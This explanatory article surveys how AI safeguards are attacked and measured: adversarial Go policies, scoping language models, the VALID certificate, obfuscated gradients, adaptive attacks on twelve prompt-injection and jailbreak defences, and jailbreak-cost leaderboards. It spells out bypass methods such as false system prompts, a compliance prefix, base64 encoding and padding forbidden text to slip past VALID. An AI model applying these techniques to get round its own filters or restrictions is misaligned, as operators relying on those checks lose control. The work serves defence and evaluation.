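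Both school districts had asked Waymo to narrow its operating domain by suspending service while children travel to and from school. Waymo could enforce that rule with a clock and a school calendar, without relying on a car to recognise a bus or a remote assistant to read the bus's lights correctly. The drawback is that nobody could take a Waymo during those hours.

### Attackers who follow the rules

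An attacker can work within the conditions that an operating domain allows. The tape on the stop sign fooled a vision system without fog, darkness or an unmapped road, so a monitor that checked only the weather and the map would not have raised an alarm.

The board game Go is a cleaner test because its rules fully define the domain. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. A program never faces an illegal move, so no input can fall outside the domain. The best programs also play far better than any human.

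Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacker by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo, whose network the attacker could query but not inspect. When KataGo played without looking ahead, the first version of the attacker tricked it into passing too early. The researchers blocked this with a hard-coded rule and trained another attacker against the patched program.

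The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and KataGo did not detect that the ring was about to be captured. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of games against a version that examined 10 million positions per move. Even amateurs could beat the attacker, but it had learned to exploit a particular weakness in KataGo. Human experts could then exploit the same weakness without a computer's help.

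KataGo's developer added examples of the ring attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
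|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

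Training against a known attack worked well against that attack. One retrained version of KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but the attacker won 92% of games after further training that used 8% of the computation the defence had taken. The attacker from the ninth round also won 90% of games at its best setting. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and people could easily see how to defend against them. The gift attack instead induced KataGo to give up two stones for no good reason, and KataGo later lost the game as a result.

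The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that the new ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. These win rates are for networks from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

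Researchers have since used legal moves to attack chess models too. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that generate games one move at a time. In one attack, the attacker plays the legal move that makes the model most likely to reply with an illegal one.

Attacking a Go program is easier in some ways than attacking a vehicle. The attackers could play unlimited games against a copy that never changed, while a vehicle's operator can restrict access to its model and update it when attacks appear. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that adapt while an attacker is still learning. In other ways Go is easier to defend, because the program has trained against an opponent from the start and a player has few possible moves on each turn. An attacker on a public road has many more options, such as putting tape on a sign.

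## Keeping a language model to one subject

A shuttle bus can check the temperature with a thermometer, but no instrument measures whether a message is about a shop's orders. The retailer's assistant runs on a general language model that can also write poems, computer code or tax advice. Anyone who gets it to do this spends the retailer's computing budget and may embarrass the company by publishing the result.

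Researchers use the term *scoping* for restricting a model to one subject or task. A scoped assistant allows a short list of subjects and refuses everything else, whereas the filters for weapons questions block only the subjects on a forbidden list. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues compare scoping to the security practice of blocking all access by default and then granting narrow permissions.

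### Four ways to restrict a general model

The simplest way to keep a language model to one subject is a *system prompt*, an instruction that the developer places before every conversation, such as "Answer only questions about orders, and decline everything else." A developer can write one in a minute, but a user can try to persuade the model to ignore it.

A *topic filter* checks whether each request is on the permitted subject. Several companies sell such filters as a service, though Delcourt and colleagues note that the companies don't always disclose how the filters work. A developer can also build one as a probe of the main model's activations.

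The other two methods change the model itself. Fine-tuning on refusals trains the model to answer on-topic requests well and to give a fixed refusal to off-topic ones. Circuit Breakers disrupt the model's activations on off-topic requests, as they normally do on harmful ones.

### The IBM comparison

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models with Circuit Breakers*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) at IBM Research compared these methods, mostly on Mistral-7B, a small open model. In each experiment they allowed one or more kinds of task, such as judging whether a review is positive or negative, and treated other kinds as off-topic. They usually trained on 2,048 allowed and 2,048 off-topic requests, then tested on 256 new requests of each kind. Some test requests were of kinds that did not appear in training. Every trained model also had a system prompt stating its task.

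The researchers assumed an attacker who was a user and could edit only their own message. The table shows how often three versions of the model refused off-topic requests when the allowed task was judging reviews. Except in the last row, the figures are averages over three kinds of request absent from training: school maths problems, general knowledge questions and everyday requests such as recipes.

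| What the attacker does | System prompt only | Fine-tuned on refusals | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a false system prompt that allows the new task | 28.5% | 1.4% | 40.3% |
| Includes a worked example of the new task | 2.4% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| Starts with an ordinary on-topic exchange | 81.4% | 0.9% | 84.9% |
| Adds "Sure, here's a response to your request:" | 41.1% | 0.8% | 55.7% |
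| Has another model rewrite the request repeatedly (10 requests of each kind) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fine-tuning did worse than the system prompt alone. It had worked well on the kinds of request used in training when there were no attacks, so testing only those would have badly misled a developer. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the model's activations only near the end of a prompt, while Circuit Breakers changed them throughout, which may explain why Circuit Breakers were harder to get around.

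After fine-tuning followed by Circuit Breakers, the model refused every off-topic request that came with a false system prompt, and it refused no allowed requests. But when the researchers encoded requests in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, it refused none of the six kinds of request it had been trained to refuse. The lack of refusals overstates the attack's success, because models mostly gave useless replies to encoded requests, such as an encoded "Hello world!".

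The refusal counts are also approximate because a program counted an answer as a refusal if a word such as "cannot" appeared near the start or if the answer kept repeating itself. The check for repetition was included because Circuit Breakers often produce gibberish. Asked for a letter to the user's younger self, the model with only a system prompt wrote one, while the model with Circuit Breakers produced text like "words words TV, words TV". A shop would have to detect such output and replace it with a polite message.

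The probe resisted the repeated rewriting best in this experiment, but it also tended to refuse allowed requests. On Granite, another small model, fine-tuning did much better than on Mistral, and Circuit Breakers alone did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of request, so a developer can't assume the best method for one model will be best for another. Yunis and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was close to perfect.

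### Training with few off-topic examples

A developer can't collect examples of everything a shop assistant should refuse. The IBM team tested how much variety is needed by increasing the number of off-topic categories in training while keeping the total number of examples the same.

When the allowed task was judging reviews and training covered only one off-topic category, Circuit Breakers were the best at refusing unfamiliar kinds of request, whether or not the model was fine-tuned first. As the researchers added categories, the probe caught up, as did preference optimisation with refusals as the preferred answers. Circuit Breakers without prior fine-tuning got worse. Yunis and colleagues suggest that disrupting many different kinds of request at once makes the training problem harder.

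The pattern didn't hold when they allowed only news summarising and used other kinds of summarising as the only off-topic examples. In that case, both versions of Circuit Breakers were very poor at refusing unrelated requests, while preference optimisation did well. The number of examples mattered less than the choice of method, and most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples.

Delcourt and colleagues reached similar conclusions with two smaller models, which they tried to restrict to science and technology questions. System prompts often made the models less accurate without keeping them on the subject. Simple classifiers using the models' activations distinguished science and technology questions from others with over 90% accuracy. But the experiment was small, and the weaker model answered only 33% of the multiple-choice science questions correctly before any restriction.

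### A bound that holds for every prompt

None of these methods comes with a proof. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, proposed a guarantee that puts no limit on what an attacker may type. For a particular answer *y*, it requires that

P(system returns *y*, given prompt *x*) ≤ ε  for every possible prompt *x*

They call this an *atomic certificate*. A *domain certificate* extends it to a set of forbidden answers, each of which must have a probability of at most ε whatever the prompt. The set doesn't have to include everything off-topic. The developer of a medical chatbot might leave out "The sky is blue", which does no harm, but would include instructions for tax fraud. They might also include love poems if they worry about people using the chatbot as a free poetry service.

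Emde and colleagues designed an algorithm called VALID to obtain such a certificate. It uses a general model that answers users and a much smaller *guide* model trained only on text from the permitted domain.

1. The main model writes an answer *y* to the prompt *x*. The system records L(*y*|*x*), the probability of that exact answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
2. The guide computes G(*y*), the probability that it would have written the same answer. It doesn't see the prompt.
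3. The system returns the answer if L(*y*|*x*) / G(*y*) is at most 2^(*kN*), where *N* is the number of tokens in the answer and *k* is a setting that the developer chooses.
4. Otherwise it discards the answer and asks the main model for another, up to *T* times in all. If every answer fails, the system declines the request.

A high ratio means that the answer is natural for the main model to give to this prompt but unlikely as text in the domain. The limit grows with the answer's length because the ratio does. If the main model gives every token twice the probability that the guide does, the ratio is about 1,000 after 10 tokens and a million after 20, so a fixed limit would reject even ordinary long answers.

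The proof is short. Suppose first that the system makes only one attempt. If the ratio for *y* is over the limit, the system never returns *y* to this prompt, so the probability is zero. If the ratio is within the limit, L(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) × G(*y*), and the system can return *y* only when the main model writes it. The probability is therefore at most 2^(*kN*) × G(*y*) in both cases. Each further attempt can add at most the same amount, so

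P(system returns *y*, given *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *T* × G(*y*)

The right-hand side doesn't contain *x*. Since the guide never receives the prompt, nothing an attacker types can raise the bound for a given answer.

### A worked example

For an answer of 20 tokens, with *k* = 5 and *T* = 1, the value of 2^(*kN*) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The bound then depends on G(*y*), the probability the guide assigns to the answer. The average in the first column is the geometric mean of the guide's per-token probabilities, so raising it to the 20th power gives G(*y*).

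| Guide's average probability per token | G(*y*) | Bound on the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.05 | 9.5 × 10⁻²⁷ | 12,000 |

No probability can exceed 1, so the bound in the last row restricts nothing, which is what the developer wants for an answer about an order. The threshold is an average of 1/32, because 2⁵ is 32. The bound gets tighter as answers get longer if the average is below that threshold, and restricts nothing if the average is above it.

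Suppose an attacker asks the assistant to repeat the answer in the first row word for word. The main model might then give each token a probability of 0.9, which is 900 times the guide's figure. The limit is 32 times, so the system rejects the answer. To get past the check, the attacker has to find a prompt that lowers the main model's average probability to at most 0.032 per token, which leaves only about a 10⁻³⁰ chance of getting all 20 tokens.

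### What certification cost in the medical test

Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the main model for medical questions. They trained their 184-million-parameter guide on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a collection based on medical research papers, and then on some of Llama's own answers. They sampled forbidden answers from a general question-answering dataset with its medical categories removed.

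They then measured how many PubMedQA test questions the system could still handle. A question counted only if Llama chose the correct option (yes, no or maybe) and VALID accepted the full written answer supplied with the dataset.

| Bound for every answer in the forbidden sample | Benchmark score | Share of Llama's correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | – |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% | 9% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% | 35% |

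In a separate measurement at 10⁻⁵, VALID refused 15% of legitimate medical answers. Allowing more attempts reduces these false refusals, because a reworded answer may pass where the first one failed. Five attempts roughly halved them at most settings, while raising the bound only fivefold.

The results were much worse on medical and related questions from the MMLU exam. At a bound of 1, which any system satisfies, the score had already fallen to 37.1%, and at 10⁻¹⁰ it was 14.1%. Emde and colleagues attribute this to the guide's training on PubMedQA, which many exam answers did not resemble. They expect that training the guide on exam-style questions would help. In effect, the operating domain was text that resembled the guide's training data, which is much narrower than medicine.

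### One forbidden answer or all of them

Emde and colleagues illustrate how to choose ε with a service that handles ten requests per second and whose operator can tolerate one answer from a forbidden sample per year. They recommend a bound of about 10⁻⁹. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so any one forbidden answer would be expected to appear at most about 0.3 times a year, even if every request is an attack.

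However, the limit applies to each answer separately, so a certificate of 10⁻⁹ doesn't by itself justify the once-a-year figure for the whole sample. With 1,000 answers in the sample, the limits add up to 315 appearances a year, almost one a day. The real number could be far lower, since 10⁻⁹ is the limit for the worst answer and many others will have tighter limits.

An attacker who wants advice on tax fraud also doesn't care about the exact wording. If 20 words in the advice each have one good synonym, there are about a million versions of it. Limiting them to one appearance a year in total would require a bound of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ on each, far stricter than the 10⁻¹⁰ bound at which a third of the correct medical answers were already lost.

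Emde and colleagues certify the worst case in a sample because, as they acknowledge, adding up the bounds over every forbidden answer is intractable. Judging by the formula, the sum would be useless anyway. With the settings in the worked example, the sum over all 20-token off-topic answers is 2¹⁰⁰ times the guide's total probability of writing one. Even if the guide wrote such an answer only once in a trillion attempts, the sum would be about 10¹⁸.

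The difference between one answer and all answers also matters in practice. Emde and colleagues had Llama answer off-topic questions, with *k* set so that VALID would refuse 10% of medical answers. The figures in their appendix imply that at least a tenth of these off-topic answers had a ratio low enough to pass, without any attack. This is compatible with the certificate because each exact text was very unlikely to appear, but an operator who wants the chatbot to stay on medicine would count each of these answers as a failure.

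### Gaps in the check

Because the limit grows with the length of the answer, forbidden text can pass when it is mixed with enough permitted text. Suppose an attacker asks the retailer's assistant to describe an order at length and then add 20 tokens of something forbidden. The main model gives each forbidden token 900 times the probability that the guide does, as before, which adds about 196 to the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. The limit for 20 tokens is 100, so the system would reject the forbidden part on its own. But 100 tokens about the order, each at twice the guide's probability, add only 100 to the logarithm while raising the limit by 500. The whole answer therefore totals 296 against a limit of 600, and it passes.

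Emde and colleagues discuss a related attack in which the user asks the main model to begin its answer with a string of characters to which the guide assigns high probability. They consider the attack difficult because the attacker sees only whether an answer passes and probably has no copy of the guide. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a defender should plan for an attacker who has a copy.

The proof requires the guide to score answers without using the prompt, so the score can't reflect whether an answer fits the question. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year." This is a sensible reply to a question about filing a tax report but bad advice for someone who asks how often to shower, and the guide gives it the same score in both cases. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answer, so that the word "shower" would be part of the text the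 guide scores.

A small guide model also captures little of the meaning of the text it scores. Emde and colleagues say that it may often fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can restrict a model's output on other subjects, but VALID alone probably can't make the model behave well.

### Guarantees about the total

Two later papers bound quantities closer to the total, but neither makes a claim about every prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt. Its method concentrates on the continuations most likely to turn harmful. It is especially good at producing lower bounds on this probability, which can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt even when harmful answers are very rare. Showing that the model is safe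 is harder. With plain random sampling, a tester would need about three billion answers to one prompt, all harmless, to conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of harm is below 10⁻⁹.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) studies models that judge other models' outputs, an approach many topic filters could use. It gives guarantees about how a judge will perform on new cases from the same source as the test sample. That source may include jailbreak attempts. But the guarantees hold only if the model being judged, its settings, its system prompt and the mix of user prompts all stay the same after the test. An attacker who sees which prompts fail and switches to others changes the mix, so the guarantees no longer apply.

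| Method | Prompts covered | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | Every possible prompt | The probability of each forbidden answer separately |
| Nazeri and colleagues | One chosen prompt | The probability of any harmful answer |
| Guarantees for judges | Prompts from a fixed source | The judge's performance on average |

### Harm inside the permitted subject

An assistant can stay on its subject and still do harm. To argue for restricting what models may answer, Emde and colleagues cite a supermarket's meal planner that made the news in 2023 for suggesting toxic recipes, including one that would have produced chlorine gas, when users entered toxic ingredients. But the planner was writing recipes, as it was meant to, and a guide model trained on recipes might well have assigned a high probability to much of the text.

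The retailer's assistant has the same weakness. The shop's correspondence, used to train the guide, will include many messages like "We have approved your refund of £80", so VALID is likely to accept that sentence. Whether the customer is owed £80 depends on the order record, which the guide doesn't receive, so the payment service has to check the amount.

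## How the guarantees are tested

Apart from certificates, most evidence of robustness comes from people attacking a system and counting how often it fails. The count depends on the attack as well as the system, so a weak attack can make a poor defence look strong. Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem early.

### Blocked gradients

Image attacks usually follow the gradient of the model's loss. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every pixel value to one decimal place before the image reaches the network. Raising a value from 0.46 to 0.47 then has no effect, because both round to 0.5. The gradient is zero, so it gives the attack no direction to follow. But the network is no safer. Lowering the same value from 0.46 to 0.44 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.4, which is five times the change the attacker made.

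Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Besides rounding, a defence can obfuscate gradients by adding randomness, so that they point somewhere different each time, or by passing the image through so many steps that the gradients shrink to almost nothing. The researchers examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted, and found seven that relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, under the threat models the defenders had chosen, by estimating the gradients in ways that did not depend on the blocked step. Adversarial training with projected gradient descent was among the defences without this flaw.

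They also described signs that an attack isn't working. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes should always succeed, since it could replace a picture of a horse with one of a truck. If it doesn't, its failures at smaller sizes are no evidence of robustness. An attacker who knows everything about the model should also do at least as well as one who knows nothing, and random guessing should not find errors that a gradient search misses.

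In 2020, Croce and Hein put together AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, and a third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth uses random search and needs no gradient, so blocking the gradient doesn't stop it. An image counts toward a model's robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

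Running the same test on every model makes results comparable and shows when developers didn't try hard to break their own models. But the test doesn't adapt to each defence, so a defence that works in an unusual way still needs an attack designed for it.

### Twelve defences for language models

Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack. Nasr and colleagues describe the automated attacks on them as slow, expensive and usually less effective than skilled people. Developers have mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of old attack prompts or against general-purpose search programs run with little computation.

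For their October 2025 study of 12 published defences, Nasr and colleagues instead adapted each attack to its target, using four kinds of attacker:

- a program that follows gradients;
- a language model that learns, by reinforcement learning, to write attacks that work on the defended system;
- a search program in which a language model keeps revising the most promising attempts;
- people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

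For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed. The table gives the best result for an automated attacker.

| Defence | Threat | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Injection | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Injection | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 95% |
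| RPO | Jailbreak | Adds a safety prompt that a program has optimised | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak | Disrupts the model's activations on harmful requests | 100% |
| StruQ | Injection | Trains the model to obey only the marked instruction | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Injection | Trains the model to prefer the user's instruction | 96% |
| Protect AI | Injection | Filter | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Injection | Filter | 94% |
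| Model Armor | Injection | Filter | 90% |
| PIGuard | Injection | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Injection | Checks whether the outside text stops a model from repeating a secret | Over 80% |
| MELON | Injection | Runs the task a second time without the user's request and compares the actions | 95% |

(For Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the filters, the underlying model is Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Data Sentinel figure is the accuracy with which the system performed the attacker's task instead of the user's.)

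Meta SecAlign's developers reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for assistants that use tools. When Nasr and colleagues ran a fixed attack on AgentDojo, it succeeded 5% of the time, so differences between the two teams' set-ups explain little of the jump to 96%.

The test of MELON, which depends on a hidden request that the attacker isn't supposed to know about, shows how much the attacker's knowledge can matter. The search program succeeded on 76% of tasks with no information about the defence, and on 95% with a full description. Planning should use the 95% figure because Kerckhoffs' principle assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works.

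The researchers could compare people with the search program on 29 scenarios. For each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. However, hundreds of people tried these scenarios, and the program made only one run at each. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program.

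The success rates in the table are not a ranking of the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original test, and those tests differ in their tasks and their definitions of success. The rates also depend on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search program's success rate against Spotlighting was 47% instead of 99%. Nasr and colleagues believe that more computation would have raised the lower figure, but they did not show this.

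Even within the competition, some percentages are misleading. When PromptGuard protected one Gemini model, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% on the same task without a defence. A filter that only blocks text can't make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who entered each challenge and how often they resubmitted an attack that already worked.

The study also left out defences that fix the assistant's plan before it reads any outside text. Most of the chosen attacks could not have worked against these defences, because the text can't then change which actions the assistant takes.

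### Why fixed test sets mislead

The clearest evidence against fixed tests comes from a model with no added defence. On the AgentDojo tasks, the fixed attack never succeeded against plain GPT-5 Mini, while the search program succeeded on 75% of tasks. A developer who added a useless filter to this model and ran only the fixed attack would have measured a 0% success rate and might have credited the filter. When Nasr and colleagues added seven defences to the model, one at a time, the fixed attack still never succeeded, while the search program succeeded on between 47% and 81% of tasks.

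Old attacks are a poor sample of new ones because developers have already seen them. Testing a model on a public list of jailbreaks after training it on that list, or on similar material, mainly shows whether the training worked. In most uses of machine learning, doing well on familiar cases is still useful because many future cases will resemble them. Attackers, however, will try different attacks once they find that the familiar ones no longer work.

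A fixed test can also rank models wrongly. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a test of 15 commercial models by Cisco, which sells security products. Cisco compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker responds to refusals. Single prompts succeeded about 18% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the longer attacks succeeded 73% of the time. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts, but the longer attacks succeeded less often against it than against any other model, at about 8%. Settings also affected the results, and turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success rate of the longer attacks, from 88%.

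Failing a fixed test is still informative, because a system that old, public attacks can break is weak regardless of what a cleverer attacker could do. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that surviving automated attacks is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

### Counting expert hours

If skilled attackers always get through eventually, a percentage is of little use to a buyer, and the time they took may be more useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured this time for several systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. Experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each model to answer requests for help with biological weapons. They needed 10 minutes for the first model, using a weakness that was already public. The second required a new attack and took over seven hours, about 40 times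 the effort.

This is real progress, but the measure has weaknesses. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, calls it "a pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The measure depends on who the experts are and what they already know. Part of the 40-fold rise may have occurred only because the second developer had blocked attacks that were public by then. The comparison also covers just two systems and one team, so it doesn't show how much the times would vary with another team.

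A jailbreak time measured on one subject also doesn't apply to others. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the difference to developers' investment in protecting a narrow set of subjects. Among recent models from different companies, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. More capable models are not much harder to attack. In data from a public competition, AISI found that a model's score on a hard science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

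Hours of expert effort measure how hard an attack is to find, but someone who finds one can publish it for everyone else to use without repeating that work. By the time of the report, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Automation can also make human hours irrelevant as a measure. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and it broke filters that had withstood long testing by people.

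### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, measures the cost in dollars. In July 2026 it launched a public leaderboard comparing the safeguards of leading models. The method, which Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, set out, goes as follows:

1. Collect 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, that people combine to make jailbreaks. They allow more than 100 million combinations.
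2. Assemble 1,000 combinations at random, and have one experienced tester put together 500 more.
3. Write 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.
4. Try each combination on a few requests, drop those that do badly, and run the survivors on more.
5. Count a combination as a universal jailbreak if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.
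6. Calculate the average cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two prices are statistical lower limits, and the true cost could be far higher. For cyberattacks alone, the price for Grok 4.5 was $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI warns that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find with its own tools and are not market prices.

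All of these are fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues excluded any method that adjusts an attack in response to the model's answers, because running such a search for every combination and request would have cost too much. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore weak evidence of how well those models would resist a determined attacker. The results for the other two models are much more informative, because those models failed an easy test that their competitors passed. FAR.AI uses the test as a minimum standard that a secure model must meet, but meeting it doesn't prove that a model is secure.

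Rohin Shah, who directs work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. The study's design partly supports his objection, since Timm and colleagues chose requests that are clearly malicious and realistic but did not try to make them as dangerous as possible. A developer might reasonably guard more closely against the worst requests. But this does not explain why two other companies' models resisted the same attacks on the same requests.

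The counts are more likely to be too low than too high, because of how the researchers graded answers. Three automated graders had to agree that an answer was compliant, relevant and detailed enough. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones as successful jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the graders missed real successes equally often for every jailbreak, one that truly worked on 90% of requests would score only

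0.90 × 76.4% + 0.10 × 2.3% ≈ 69%

and would not count as universal. It would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the threshold. In biology, where the graders missed 33%, even a jailbreak that always worked would score 67%. The misses can't have been spread so evenly, since the expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the same combinations produced none on Grok 4.5, and this apparent improvement deserves some caution.

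### What zero failures can show

A test without failures, like those behind the two zeros on the leaderboard, only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, that limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of independent trials, as with the retailer's 3,000 complaints. After 1,000 trials without a failure it is about 0.3%, and at that rate a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

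The same reasoning can support a price limit like FAR.AI's. If at most 0.3% of random combinations are universal jailbreaks, someone trying combinations at random will need at least 330 attempts on average to find one.

Even one failure weakens the conclusion considerably.

| Failures in 1,000 trials | Highest rate compatible with the result | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.3% with this many failures |
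|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.47% | 1,580 |
| 2 | 0.63% | 2,100 |

Strictly speaking, fixing a failure found in testing creates a new system, and the earlier trials were of the old one. A developer who continues the same count but leaves out the failure because it "no longer happens" gets a lower failure rate than the test supports.

The numbers become forbidding when the acceptable rate is very low. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). Setting this to 5% gives *rn* = 3.0, and therefore

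*n* = 3.0 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

A good fleet could also easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance and only a 5% chance of having none. A fleet four times as safe would still have slightly less than an even chance of finishing without a death. A developer can allow for some deaths, but the test then has to be longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate its death rate to within 20%. Human drivers would have about 96 fatal accidents over that distance.

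Developers can get some evidence sooner by counting less serious events, such as minor collisions, or by using simulators. Unlike driving the 275 million miles, counting minor collisions requires assuming that they predict deaths, and using a simulator requires assuming that it resembles the road.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

This arithmetic doesn't apply to attackers, who choose inputs that make the system fail instead of drawing them at random. A failure rate depends on both the system and the source of its inputs, so a rate measured with one source can't be assumed to hold for another.

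In FAR.AI's tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of random combinations of techniques were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the combinations one expert picked from the same collection. With 18 successes in 1,000, the random test supports an upper limit of about 2.7% on the success rate of random combinations. The expert's success rate was about 17 times that limit.

Attackers' attempts are also not independent, because each can use what earlier ones revealed. Nasr and colleagues let their search program use the system's earlier responses. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without added defences, the program needed a median of 13 queries to find its first successful attack on a task.

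Testers could get a valid statistical bound by sampling attackers instead of inputs. If 60 independent teams attacked a system and all of them failed, a tester could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of similar teams would succeed with the same time and tools. But real criminals may differ from the teams who volunteer, and they may need only one success. People spent thousands of hours attacking Constitutional Classifiers, but those hours don't count as thousands of independent trials because they came from a few hundred people, many of whom would have known the same tricks.

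A certificate covers every input in its set, no matter how the attacker chooses one. Without a certificate, a tester can report only how hard people tried to break the model and what they found.

### What a test report should state

A sound report gives readers enough detail to judge whether the attack was a serious one and whether it resembles the attacks they expect. For prompt injection against the retailer's assistant, it might contain the following:

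| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, settings, system prompt and filters, all as customers use them |
| Attack set | Any email of up to 10,000 characters, without attachments |
| Attacker's knowledge | The system prompt and the design of the filters, but not the model's parameters |
| Budget | Five experienced testers for 40 hours each, plus 20,000 automated attempts |
| Success criterion | The assistant requests a refund that the order record does not support |
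| Result | Success on 3 of 50 target orders |
| False refusals | 6 of 2,000 genuine emails blocked |

Testers need to state how many attacks they allowed because success rates rise with the number of attacks. A tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 measures how often a prompt injection works within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. If every attack on Gemini had the same independent chance of working, 2.3% within 15 attacks would become 54% within 500. The published figure does not show whether the risk grows this way, so a retailer who expects 500 malicious emails needs a test with at least 500 attacks.

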